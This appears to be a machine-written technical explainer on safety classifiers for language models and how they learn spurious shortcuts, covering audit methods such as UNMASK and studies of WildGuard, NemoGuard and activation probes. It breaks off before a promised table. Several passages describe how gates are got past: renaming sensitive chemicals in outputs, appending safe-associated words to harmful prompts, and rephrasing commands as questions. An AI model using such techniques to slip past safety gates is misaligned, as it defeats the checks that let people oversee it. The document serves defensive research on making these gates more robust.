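# Training safety classifiers to rely on task-relevant features instead of spurious shortcuts

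## Safety gates, shortcuts and the causal terms

A safety gate is a classifier that allows or blocks a text or an action. Papers also call it a guard model, filter or safeguard. Companies put gates around the large language models they offer because models trained to refuse harmful requests still miss some, and because a separate classifier can be updated without changing the model. Most gates are themselves language models, often smaller than the one they protect. Developers train them on examples labeled harmful or safe under a written policy.

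A gate can do well on such examples for the wrong reason. Suppose the harmful prompts in the training data are mostly commands and the safe ones mostly questions. A classifier can then sort most of them by grammar, but it will also block harmless commands and pass dangerous questions. Sentence form is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that the classifier uses and that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on harm. A task-relevant feature, such as the writer's intent or what an answer would enable someone to do, does bear on harm under the policy.

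### Where a gate sits and how it errs

Some safety gates check the user's prompt before any model answers it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes one that classifies the prompt. The application then decides whether to block the prompt, pass it to a larger classifier or send it to a human reviewer.

A gate placed after the model has more information because it reads the response, but a response can mislead when read without its prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers got a model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocuous words, and a gate that received only the output could miss the harm. They addressed this with a gate that classifies the output together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Anthropic runs gates on every request to its Fable models and may stop an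 answer before it begins or partway through. A less capable model often answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

The third place is before an agent acts. An agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, change files and send data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate that checks such actions in the company's programming tool before they run, in place of a human who clicks "approve". In August 2026, Anthropic made this gate the default for new sessions on several of its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

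A safety gate can make two kinds of error. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through. Developers can usually lower one rate by letting the other rise. Anthropic published both rates for the two-stage gate in Claude Code. The fast first stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first has flagged, cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the false-negative rate to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so it represents about nine missed actions.

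Small false-positive rates matter because harmful traffic is rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a gate that wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests will block about five of them for every harmful one it receives. That is why Cunningham and colleagues worked to lower these rates. Their newer system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, while its predecessor refused 0.38%. Sometimes a company knowingly accepts more errors. Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 with a gate that blocked almost all biology queries, because it judged that missing a request for help with a biological weapon would do far more harm than frustrating many students and doctors (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

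Shortcuts are a separate problem from this trade-off. A gate that relies on a shortcut makes both kinds of error, and moving its threshold reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

### Why ordinary training picks up shortcuts

An invented data set of 1,000 prompts illustrates the problem with simple counts. Half of the prompts are harmful, and each is either an imperative ("Explain how to ...") or a question ("How does one ...?").

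| | Imperative | Question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Safe | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The rule "block every imperative" classifies 400 harmful prompts and 400 safe ones correctly, which is 80% accuracy. It misses all 100 harmful questions and blocks all 100 safe imperatives. The grammar of a request doesn't affect how harmful it is, since anyone can rephrase a command as a question that asks for the same thing.

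Ordinary training has no defence against this. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n examples, each a text xᵢ with a label yᵢ, it looks for the classifier f with the lowest average loss over the pooled data:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output of f moves away from the label. The formula has no term for why a feature correlates with the label. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that ERM assumes future data will follow the same distribution as the training data, which makes every correlation legitimate to use. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) applies the same argument to agents trained to resist attacks: when certain keywords correlate with the attack label, the model can lower the loss by relying on them, without learning what makes a text a threat.

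In the example, a classifier that outputs a 50% chance of harm for every prompt has an average log loss of 0.69. Outputting 80% for imperatives and 20% for questions reduces the loss to 0.50, so minimizing the loss favors this shortcut.

A classifier that can estimate the writer's intent may still rely on sentence form if the estimate is not accurate enough. Suppose the estimate is correct for 75% of prompts and its errors are unrelated to sentence form. The estimate then multiplies or divides the odds of harm by 3, while sentence form multiplies or divides them by 4, so form determines the verdict whenever the two disagree. The best classifier by ERM's standard therefore gives the same verdicts as "block every imperative", even though it has a usable estimate of intent.

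Now suppose the estimate of intent is correct for 90% of prompts. Its factor is 9, so it outweighs form when the two disagree, and at a threshold of 50% the verdicts follow intent. Form still changes the score, even though it doesn't change these verdicts. A prompt that the classifier estimates to have harmful intent gets a 97% probability of harm if it is an imperative and 69% if it is a question. An operator who blocks only above 90% to keep false positives low will therefore let every harmful question through.

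### Three ways a shortcut arises

The table of counts doesn't show why imperatives and harm are correlated. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms, using causal graphs inspired by Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues' *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). An arrow in these graphs runs from a cause to its effect. All three mechanisms occur when people create gate data, and any of them could have produced the 1,000 prompts.

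**The label generates the feature (harm → form).** A developer might use a language model to write training examples, with an instruction for harmful ones that makes four in five come out as commands and an instruction for safe ones that yields mostly questions. The wording then depends on the label. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a similar problem in an early design that translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. Because non-Latin script appeared only in harmful examples, the classifier was nearly certain that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was unsafe. The developers fixed this by translating safe prompts as well.

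**A confounder influences both the label and the feature (harm ← source → form).** For example, a data set might combine 500 prompts written by security testers, all harmful and mostly commands, with 500 from a public forum, all safe and mostly questions. The source then determines the label and influences the grammar. Public data for detecting malicious prompts is much like this. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, evaluated 17 data sets after merging two of the original 18. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so in those eleven any formatting habit that identifies the data set also identifies the label. A classifier using a language model's internal activations identified the correct data set 96.6% of the time. In data for gates that read responses, the confounder can be the model that wrote the response. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues,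 2026) describes how safety-trained models contribute both refusals and safe labels.

Machine-learning papers often use "confounder" loosely for the shortcut feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, advises against this. The narrower causal sense is the useful one here, with the source as the confounder and the sentence form as the shortcut.

**Selection can link harm and grammar (harm → kept ← form).** In a set of 1,600 prompts, with 400 each of harmful questions, harmful imperatives, safe questions and safe imperatives, grammar and harm are unrelated. A quality filter then discards three quarters of the harmful questions because they look too mild, and three quarters of the safe imperatives because they look suspicious, which leaves the counts in the table above. No prompt changed and neither property influenced the other, but whether a prompt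 was kept depended on both. A filter in the *HaloGuard 1.0* pipeline has the same structure. It rejects or rewrites safe prompts near a dangerous topic when they drift into operational detail. There is good reason for this, since instructions for harm should not be labelled safe. But it also leaves fewer detailed safe prompts on those topics, so a classifier could learn to treat detail itself as a sign of harm.

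A developer can't tell from the counts which mechanism produced them, and so has to know how the data came about. Veitch and colleagues prove that a classifier whose output does not respond to a cue must satisfy different statistical conditions under different causal graphs. If the label generates the text, the gate should block imperatives and questions at equal rates among the harmful prompts, and at equal rates among the safe ones. If the text determines the label and a hidden common cause links the label to the cue, the rates should be equal across all prompts. A perfect gate on the 1,000 prompts blocks 400 of 500 imperatives and 100 of 500 questions. It meets the first condition and badly fails the second, so a developer who enforced the second condition on data of the first kind would train a correct gate to make mistakes.

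### Changing one feature and leaving the rest

Causal inference has separate notation for observing a feature and setting it. In the table, 80% of the imperative prompts are harmful, so P(harmful | imperative) = 0.8. If we rewrite all 1,000 prompts as imperatives and change nothing else about them, half are still harmful, so P(harmful | do(imperative)) = 0.5. The do() marks an intervention, which changes one feature and leaves the rest as they were.

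The same operation applies to the gate's decision. For the rule "block every imperative", the probability of a block is 1 under do(imperative) and 0 under do(question). If a gate's decisions do not depend on grammar, the two probabilities are equal. Equal probabilities do not prove that the decisions are independent of grammar, because the gate may wrongly release 50 prompts after the rewriting and wrongly block 50 others, leaving the average unchanged. Veitch and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, counterfactual invariance, which requires the output for each text to stay the same whatever value the cue takes.

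Changing one feature of a text and leaving the rest untouched is an ideal. Turning a command into a question, for example, also changes its length and politeness, and perhaps how urgent it sounds. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding and verifying shortcuts in text classifiers, acknowledges that an edit can remove the target pattern but cannot hold every other property fixed. The effects it measures are therefore those of the whole edit, and they give only an upper bound on what the feature itself contributes.

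### Spurious under which policy?

Sentence form is an easy case because it is irrelevant under any sensible policy, but words are harder. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates two properties that people tend to blur when they call a feature "spurious". A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were removed. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text without it would produce the label. The imperative scores close to zero on both. In a request for a way to release chlorine gas in a crowded room, the phrase "chlorine gas" is necessary, because replacing it with "balloons" makes the request harmless. But the phrase is far from sufficient, because adding it to a question about the First World War doesn't make the question harmful.

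A gate should use such a phrase together with the rest of the sentence. It is a mistake for the gate to rely on the phrase alone. This complicates testing, because a gate that changes its verdict when someone replaces the phrase may be working correctly.

In a similar case involving gates for agents, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, examined recorded agent steps in which a pair of tags encloses any text from outside. All 352 unsafe steps contained the tags, as did 321 of the 868 safe ones. A gate that blocked on the tags alone would catch every unsafe step but also stop 37% of the safe ones. The tags indicate risk because they show that untrusted text has entered the conversation, but they do not establish whether the agent's next action is harmful.

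How much weight a feature deserves also depends on the policy. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious for a given use. When the rules for Fable 5's biology gate covered nearly all of biology, a query's topic was almost enough to determine the correct verdict. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules to allow everyday health questions and biology teaching, retrained the gate on new data and measured about 85% fewer biology queries going to the weaker model. Under the new rules, a gate that still blocked on topic alone would be using a shortcut, even though the wording of the queries had not changed. The correct verdict may also depend on facts outside the text. The same upload command is routine if it sends code to a team's private repository and a leak if it sends code to a public one, and Anthropic now has its gate check the destination.

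### A shift and an opponent

A shortcut does no damage as long as the classifier's inputs resemble its training data. This resemblance can end in two ways, which require different evidence.

In a shift, the frequency of a cue changes for reasons unrelated to the gate. For example, new users arrive or the company opens the product in another country, and half of harmful requests are now questions. An opponent, by contrast, deliberately words a harmful text so that it passes the gate. The two can affect a gate's performance very differently. The earlier gate with the 90% estimate of intent and the 90% threshold blocks a prompt only if it is an imperative and the estimated intent is harmful. It catches 72% of harmful prompts on data like the training set, 45% after the shift, and none from an opponent who phrases every request as a question.

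The loss under a shift is an average over the new distribution, while the loss against an opponent is the highest, for each harmful text, over all rewordings that keep the harm intact. The opponent can also use cues that no developer has thought of. Removing the dependence on sentence form would bring the gate's 45% back up, because sentence form was what had changed, but it would stop the opponent only if no other cue of similar strength were left.

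Fomin explicitly distinguishes tests under distribution shift from tests by attackers who adapt to the defence, and presents the first as a complement to the second. His classifiers separated malicious from benign prompts almost perfectly on new prompts from familiar data sets, with an AUC of 0.996 (the chance that a random malicious prompt scores above a random benign one). On data sets absent from training, the AUC was 0.912. Results from deliberate attacks can just as easily be mistaken for performance in ordinary use. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had attacked the gate in Claude Code and the gate's developers had strengthened it, it missed 7% of the attacks. Anthropic warns against taking this for the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find where the gate fails.

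## How to find the shortcuts a classifier uses

Developers can't identify a classifier's shortcuts from the training data alone. A strong correlation between a cue and the label shows that the classifier could rely on the cue, but developers have to examine the trained classifier to find out whether it does.

Much of the evidence for this comes from natural language inference, where a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The people who wrote the hypotheses for the standard data sets had habits, such as using negation in contradictions. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on only the hypotheses from one data set. It chose the right label for 70% of test examples without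 seeing the premises. A RoBERTa trained on both sentences reached 91%, and a skeptic might suspect that it had mostly learned the same habits.

Researchers tested whether RoBERTa relied on the hypothesis alone by taking examples whose labels a simpler model could guess from the hypothesis and rewriting the premises by hand so that a different label became correct. A classifier that relied on the hypothesis would mostly repeat the old label. RoBERTa gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change, but in only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. It therefore used the premise, but less reliably for some label changes than others. A wider study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that reliance on only part of the input varies with the task and the data.

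An auditor therefore has to test the classifier itself. *UNMASK*, which Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava published in August 2026, does this in four steps that also apply to a safety gate. They tested it on BERT and RoBERTa, two small models whose shortcuts earlier research had already identified, so it is still unknown how well it works on the larger models now used as gates.

### Write each cue as a test

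The auditor starts with a list of surface features, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. For the 1,000 prompts of the running example, a program could check whether the first word is on a list of imperative verbs. The program always returns the same result for the same text, and the auditor can reuse it later to check edits or to group data for retraining. Asking a language model whether the feature is present is less reliable. In Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison, Qwen3-32B matched the programs' results on 94% of checks overall, but on only 85% when a feature combined several conditions.

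*UNMASK* uses GPT-4o to propose cues. GPT-4o reads 40 examples at a time, without their labels, and suggests patterns that a program could detect. From 5,000 examples of MNLI, an inference data set, it produced 625 candidates, and 172 were left after removing duplicates and faulty programs. Hiding the labels makes it harder for GPT-4o to propose the answer itself as a cue. But GPT-4o also has no information about how the data was created, so a developer who remembers, for example, that one supplier wrote all the harmful prompts should add related cues by hand.

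Word statistics can suggest candidate shortcuts with less effort. Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if unrelated, but it tends to rank very rare words highest. Weighting it by frequency favors common words too much. With that weighting, Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found only one explicit negation among the top 15 word pairs, and found more by weighting by the logarithm of the frequency instead.

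A ranking of words can't produce a cue like "the response is long" or "the text contains a list". It can also miss important words. Ravuru and Srivastava compared the methods on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled toxic or not. The ten words with the highest mutual information were all insults. The cues from GPT-4o included the names of religious, racial and sexual minorities. An operator would surely want to know if a toxicity filter reacted to those names.

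### Keep the cues that go with a label

The second step measures how strongly each cue goes with each label. The usual measure is the odds ratio, which Albert (2017), in *Biostatistics*, defines as ad/bc for a table with a and b in its first row and c and d in its second. For the running example it is

(400 × 400) / (100 × 100) = 16

The odds of harm are 4 to 1 among imperatives and 1 to 4 among questions, so the odds ratio is 16. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. The odds ratio suits safety classifier data because it doesn't depend on how many harmful examples the developer collected. If there were only 50 harmful prompts in the same mix, 40 imperatives and 10 questions, the ratio would still be 16, but the share of imperatives that are harmful would drop from 80% to 29%.

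Ten prompts split 4, 1, 1 and 4 would also have an odds ratio of 16, but ten prompts are too few to be strong evidence. Fisher's exact test accounts for the number of prompts. It holds the row and column totals fixed and computes the probability of a table at least as lopsided as the observed one if cue and label were unrelated. That probability is 21% for the ten prompts and practically zero for the 1,000.

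Testing many cues produces false positives. With 172 cues and three labels there are 516 tests, and at the usual 5% level about 26 could pass by chance. *UNMASK* uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the cutoff until no more than 5% of the accepted associations should be false on average. It then repeats the test on a held-out 30% of the examples and drops the associations that don't replicate.

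In a large data set, however, trivial associations are statistically significant too. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models data set builders as discarding some of the examples in which a word appears with an unexpected label. If they discard one in ten, the word goes with its expected label 52.6% of the time instead of 50%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove this bias, but makes it easier to detect. In 100 occurrences of the word it looks like chance, while in 10,000 it is significant even under the strict correction that Gardner and colleagues used for testing 28,000 words at once.

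That is the reason to set a minimum effect size, and *UNMASK* requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5. But a minimum can exclude words that influence classifiers. Gardner and colleagues found that common words with slight but well-established associations, such as "for" and "near", still have an effect. On one inference data set, these words on their own raised the probability of their associated label by 8 to 15 points more than words with little evidence of association did. An auditor worried about ordinary traffic can probably ignore such cues, but one who expects an attacker should set a lower minimum, since an attacker can put many weak cues into one text.

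*UNMASK*'s second filter discards any cue that occurs in more than 90% of a label's examples, on the assumption that the cue is part of what the label means. This filter deserves more suspicion because it can discard a real shortcut. In the MNLI data, the cue with the largest effect was that premise and hypothesis shared more than two words. It occurred in 88.5% of the implications, so the filter nearly discarded it. In gate data, the filter would discard a refusal phrase that opens nearly every safe response. The auditor should therefore read the discarded cues.

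### Look where the cue and the label disagree

The third step uses the classifier's predictions on existing texts. The auditor selects examples that contain the cue but don't have its usual label, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label anyway. In the running example, the auditor compares how often the gate blocks safe imperatives with how often it blocks safe questions.

The result of this check depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the earlier gate, whose estimate of intent is correct for 90% of prompts, blocks 10% of safe imperatives and 10% of safe questions, so the check shows no difference. At 90%, it blocks 10% of the safe imperatives and none of the safe questions. The auditor should use the threshold at which the gate will run, or compare scores instead of block rates.

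This check is easy to run but rules out few cues. All ten of the cues that Ravuru and Srivastava selected from MNLI passed it on both models, including several that the fourth step then rejected. The excess errors may come from another feature that often appears with the cue. For example, if safe imperatives are more often about chemistry than safe questions are, a gate that is too sensitive to chemistry will seem too sensitive to grammar.

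### Edit the cue out

To separate the two, the auditor removes the cue from a text, keeps the meaning, and looks at how the prediction changes. In *UNMASK*, GPT-4o writes the edit and the cue's own program confirms that the cue is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the edited text without seeing the intended label, and if its label differs from the original one, GPT-4o tries again. For each accepted pair the measure is

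Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where "label" is the one the cue goes with. A cue counts as used if Δp averages below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value under 0.01. The whole MNLI run, from proposing cues to checking edits, cost about $10, so there is little reason to stop at the third step.

Measuring probabilities reveals effects that are too small to change a verdict. When an auditor rephrases an apparently harmful imperative as a question, the score from the gate with the 90% estimate of intent drops by 28 points, but no verdict changes at a threshold of 50%. Some commercial gates return only a verdict. For these, the auditor can count the pairs in which only the original was blocked (b) and the pairs in which only the edited version was blocked (c). McNemar's test, which Albert gives for such paired data, uses the statistic (b − c)²/(b +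 c). Equal numbers of changes in the two directions cancel out in this statistic, as they do in an average Δp, so both counts belong in the audit report.

BERT used nine of the ten MNLI cues, and RoBERTa used six. This table lists six of the ten, with the average change in BERT's probability after removing each cue.

| Cue | Label it goes with | Odds ratio | Change in points | Shown to be used by |
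|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implication | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes ("all", "none") in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There" or "is" in premise, "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
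| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

A cue's odds ratio is a poor guide to whether a classifier uses it. The three cues that both models used have the lowest ratios in the table. The models may have used them because they are common, whereas the cue with the highest ratio occurs in only 1% of contradictions. The two models also learned different things from the same data, so an audit applies only to the trained classifier it tested and has to be repeated after retraining or a change of base model.

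The last row is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 27 pairs of texts were available for that cue, and its average effect on BERT was larger than that of the cue above it, which passed. Ravuru and Srivastava calculated that a test with so few pairs had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They still think the cue is probably unused, but the data show only that the test didn't detect its use. A test would need about 120 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect at the 1% level, so an auditor may have to write extra examples for a rare cue.

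The most one-sided result came from film reviews, where the task is to tell praise from criticism. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" had odds ratios of around 5. *UNMASK* had enough examples to test five cues in one data set and eight in another, and by its criteria BERT used none of them. The average changes were below one point. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this because such words express what the task measures, but a classifier can depend on relevant words too. A more likely explanation is that the edited review still expresses the same opinion in other words, which BERT picks up. The test covered one model and one training run.

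### How far to trust an edit

An edit that accidentally changes the correct label can make a classifier appear to use a shortcut when it doesn't. Suppose one edit in ten turns a contradiction into a neutral pair. A perfect classifier's probability of contradiction then falls by 100 percentage points on those edits and by 10 on average across all edits.

A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits for *UNMASK* and judged that 94 had kept their label (49 of 50 from CivilComments and 45 of 50 from MNLI). The five MNLI failures were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely", but effects of 7 to 15 points are small enough for such failures to matter. For three cues that BERT used, the same edits hardly changed RoBERTa's predictions. If altered labels had caused the change in BERT's predictions, RoBERTa's should have changed too. This comparison can't rule out altered labels for the six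 cues that affected both models.

Edits can also remove too little. In one published example, a hypothesis denies that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". The program's list of negations includes "can't" but not "cannot", so it counts the negation as removed. A classifier that responds to negation in general would still respond to the edited version, so the measured effect would be too small.

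The more common problem is that an edit changes other properties along with the cue. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with a reward model, which scores responses for use in training. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the openings to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as though starting with a vowel had lowered the score.

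To cancel out unintended changes such as corrected typos, Reber and colleagues rewrite each text twice and compare the two rewrites. In their example, GPT-4o's second rewrite changed the opening back to a vowel but left the typos corrected, and the score stayed at −5.6. The comparison therefore correctly shows that the opening vowel has no effect. Someone auditing a safety classifier could similarly turn an imperative into a question and back, then compare the two rewritten versions. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

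Rewriting a text twice, first to change the cue and then to restore it, corrects for the rewriter's side effects only if they are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the cue. Politeness violates the first assumption because turning a command into a question tends to make it more polite, and turning it back removes that politeness. Probabilities often violate the second because they flatten out near 0 and 1, so an auditor should compare log-odds instead.

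An auditor can remove cues one at a time or all together. If two cues in a text point to the same label, removing only one may change the prediction little because the other still supports it. Joint removal, the default in *UNMASK*, avoids this problem. But it attributes the effect of the whole edit to every cue, so an auditor who has to decide which cue to fix also needs to remove cues individually.

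The CivilComments results illustrate the difference. *UNMASK* selected ten cues for the toxic label:

- religious keywords
- racial or ethnic identifiers
- names of ethnic, religious or racial groups
- mentions of race or ethnicity
- social issues such as racism and sexism
- terms related to racism or supremacy
- terms for sexual orientation
- frequent use of "you"
- interjections
- derogatory words such as "idiot"

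Joint removal showed that both models used all ten cues. The drops ranged from 24 to 67 points, far more than a few altered labels could explain. Four of the cues are based on racial terms, including "black" and "white", and their drops on BERT were all between 46 and 52 points, so they should hardly count as four separate findings. Removing one cue at a time still showed that BERT used nine of them, but not that it used interjections.

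### Which cues are shortcuts, and which ones the tests miss

A cue can pass all four steps and still be one that the classifier should consider. In CivilComments, for example, the largest drop came from derogatory words, which are plainly related to toxicity. A cue's weight in the classifier doesn't show whether it is spurious either. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) describes a film-review classifier in which the name of the actor Seagal had a larger weight than the word "failure".

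Researchers disagree about which correlations count as spurious. Gardner and colleagues hold that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. Even "amazing" should give no information about the label by itself, since it can be sarcastic or follow a "not". Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, contrasts this with a causal view, on which a correlation is spurious if no direct causal link explains it. Gardner and colleagues' standard is useful for building a hard test set but makes a poor audit gate, because the auditor would have to flag "idiot" and "Muslim" alike. A toxicity policy should treat those words very differently, which Joshi and colleagues' distinction between irrelevant features and necessary but insufficient ones allows.

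The same question arises for refusals. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first two steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses. In its safety subset, refusal phrases in answers to prompts about personal information were associated with the preferred response at an odds ratio of 161, and apologetic words in general at 25.5. Refusing may well be right in such cases, so part of this association is intended. They didn't test any model on this data, so their results don't show whether any reward model or gate relies on the phrases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) demonstrates a possible next step by filtering candidate biases of reward models with counterfactual tests, which leaves six.

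The list omits shortcuts based on features that no short program can detect reliably. For example, a gate might treat an academic tone as safe or fiction as harmful. In another part of RewardBench2, none of 95 candidate cues was significant. The data there may contain no surface cues, or some that the programs could not express.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) starts from the classifier's internal activations instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks these activations into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The paper's tool displays the texts that activate a feature, the classifier's errors on those texts and how its predictions vary with the feature's strength. In a classifier of news topics, for example, one feature responded to sports statistics. The tool can give an auditor candidate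 shortcuts that nobody had thought to list. The displays show only correlations, so the auditor still has to confirm each candidate by editing the concept out of texts. A person or another model has to judge whether the concept is really gone, because there is no program to check this.

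## Which shortcuts have been found in safety gates

Researchers have found signs of shortcuts in guard models, in small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations, and in defences against prompt injection. None of these studies includes all four steps of a full audit, so the strength of their evidence depends on their controls. The direction of the errors also matters, because some shortcuts mainly make a gate block safe text while others make it let harmful text through.

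### Question words in guard models

The imbalance in the running example, with mostly harmful commands and mostly safe questions, also exists in the training data of WildGuard, an open guard model from the Allen Institute for AI. Language models wrote much of that data. One safe prompt reads "How do I crush the competition and come out on top?", while a harmful one begins "Write a blog post". Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, measured how strongly each word goes with a label by its local mutual information (LMI). For a word w and a label y this is

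LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is the probability that the word and the label occur together, p(y | w) is the probability of the label given the word, and p(y) is the label's overall probability. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information from the audit, and the factor in front of it gives common words more weight. If every question in the running example ends in a question mark, the question mark has an LMI of 0.4 × log 1.6 = 0.19 with the safe label. A word that occurs in only ten prompts, all safe, gets 0.01 × log 2 = 0.007, although it predicts the label perfectly. LMI is therefore useful for finding cues that could affect many verdicts, but it tends to miss rare ones that an attacker might use.

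In WildGuard's data, the five entries with the highest LMI for the "safe" label were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can". "Write", "Generate" and "Create" were associated with the harmful label, but so were "for", "of" and "the".

Tasawong and colleagues ran two tests to see whether guard models rely on words associated with each label. They tested WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, using the top 100 words for each label from each model's own training data. In the first test, the prompts were just lists of 1 to 100 words associated with harm, such as "controversial target from against". Such a list contains no request, so a gate should let it pass. Both models generally blocked more of the lists as the number of words grew, which did not happen with random words from the model's vocabulary.

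The random words rule out length and missing grammar as the whole explanation. But LMI favors common words, while a model's vocabulary contains many rare ones, so the two kinds of list also differ in how familiar their words are. Some words on the harmful list, such as "controversial", are also arguably slightly related to harm. And since real users don't send lists of words, an operator can't use the test to estimate how many safe prompts the gate will block.

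The second test measured the more dangerous error, accepting harmful prompts. Tasawong and colleagues appended up to 100 safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts from ORBench, a benchmark for over-refusal. WildGuard then wrongly accepted as many as 20 of the prompts and NemoGuard as many as 135. Both models miss some harmful prompts even without the added words. Their detection rates on ORBench were 99.2% and 94.2%, which would mean about 5 and 40 misses among 683 prompts if the two sets match. On that assumption, the added words raised the share of misses from about 1% to 3% for WildGuard and from about 6% to 20% for NemoGuard.

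The researchers also appended random words, but they published those results only as a curve, so it is hard to quantify how much of the increase comes from the words' association with "safe" and how much from adding any words at all. They did not search for the most effective words, and an attacker who did could probably get more than 20% past NemoGuard. Ordinary users, however, have no reason to append a hundred stray words to a request.

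Six benchmarks provide indirect evidence about shortcuts in ordinary use. One of them, XSTest, uses 450 prompts to test for exaggerated caution. Its safe prompts contain words that sound dangerous, as in "How to kill a Python process". The table compares the words in safe prompts with WildGuard's precision, the share of blocked prompts that were harmful.

| Source of safe prompts | Safe-associated words | Harm-associated words | WildGuard's precision |
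|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33% | 17% | – |
| XSTest | 29% | 13% | 98.4% |
| WildGuard's test set | 18% | 28% | 92.6% |
| ORBench | 15% | 30% | 39.9% |

Tasawong and colleagues attribute the low precision on sets like ORBench to the change in keywords. This change may contribute, but they also took ORBench's safe prompts only from its hard subset, and WildGuard did well on its own test set despite a very similar mix of words. Keywords alone are an even weaker explanation for WildGuard's results on XSTest's harmful prompts. On average, 36% of the words in those prompts are safe-associated and only 14% are harm-associated, so a classifier that just counted keywords would pass most of them, yet WildGuard caught 91.5%.

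WildGuard therefore seems to use both keywords and a better signal, like the earlier gate that combined sentence form with an estimate of intent. Tasawong and colleagues applied a correction at prediction time, and its results are consistent with this. Reducing the influence of either group of words prevented one kind of error but caused more of the other.

### Probes that respond to the form of a request

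A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's hidden states as input. These are the internal activations the model already computes as it processes a text, so a probe adds little computation. Developers might also hope that a large model's activations represent harm itself and not just the words associated with it.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that classify prompts as harmful or harmless on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, with at most 500 examples from each, using the last layer's activations at the final token. On held-out prompts from the same two collections, the probes were right more than 98% of the time.

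Probes trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and one of two harmful sets mostly failed on new datasets. They caught between 0% and 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench, and they flagged 5% to 21% of the harmless prompts in another set, Dolly. The probes therefore failed mainly by missing harmful requests. Using larger models did not help, and probes on the first or middle layer also failed.

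The probes did well at first on a test that was easy to pass without any grasp of harm. Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences, on the same pairs of collections, and most scored above 95%. This doesn't show that the probes used the same words, and the comparison covers only the familiar collections, where both the probes and the naive Bayes classifiers did well.

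In a more direct experiment, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous parts of harmful prompts with harmless ones but kept the prompts' structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes on three models still flagged 63% to 92% of the edited prompts, depending on the datasets. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions, most of the false alarms disappeared. The table gives the share of prompts that the probes wrongly flagged, with Alpaca as the harmless training set.

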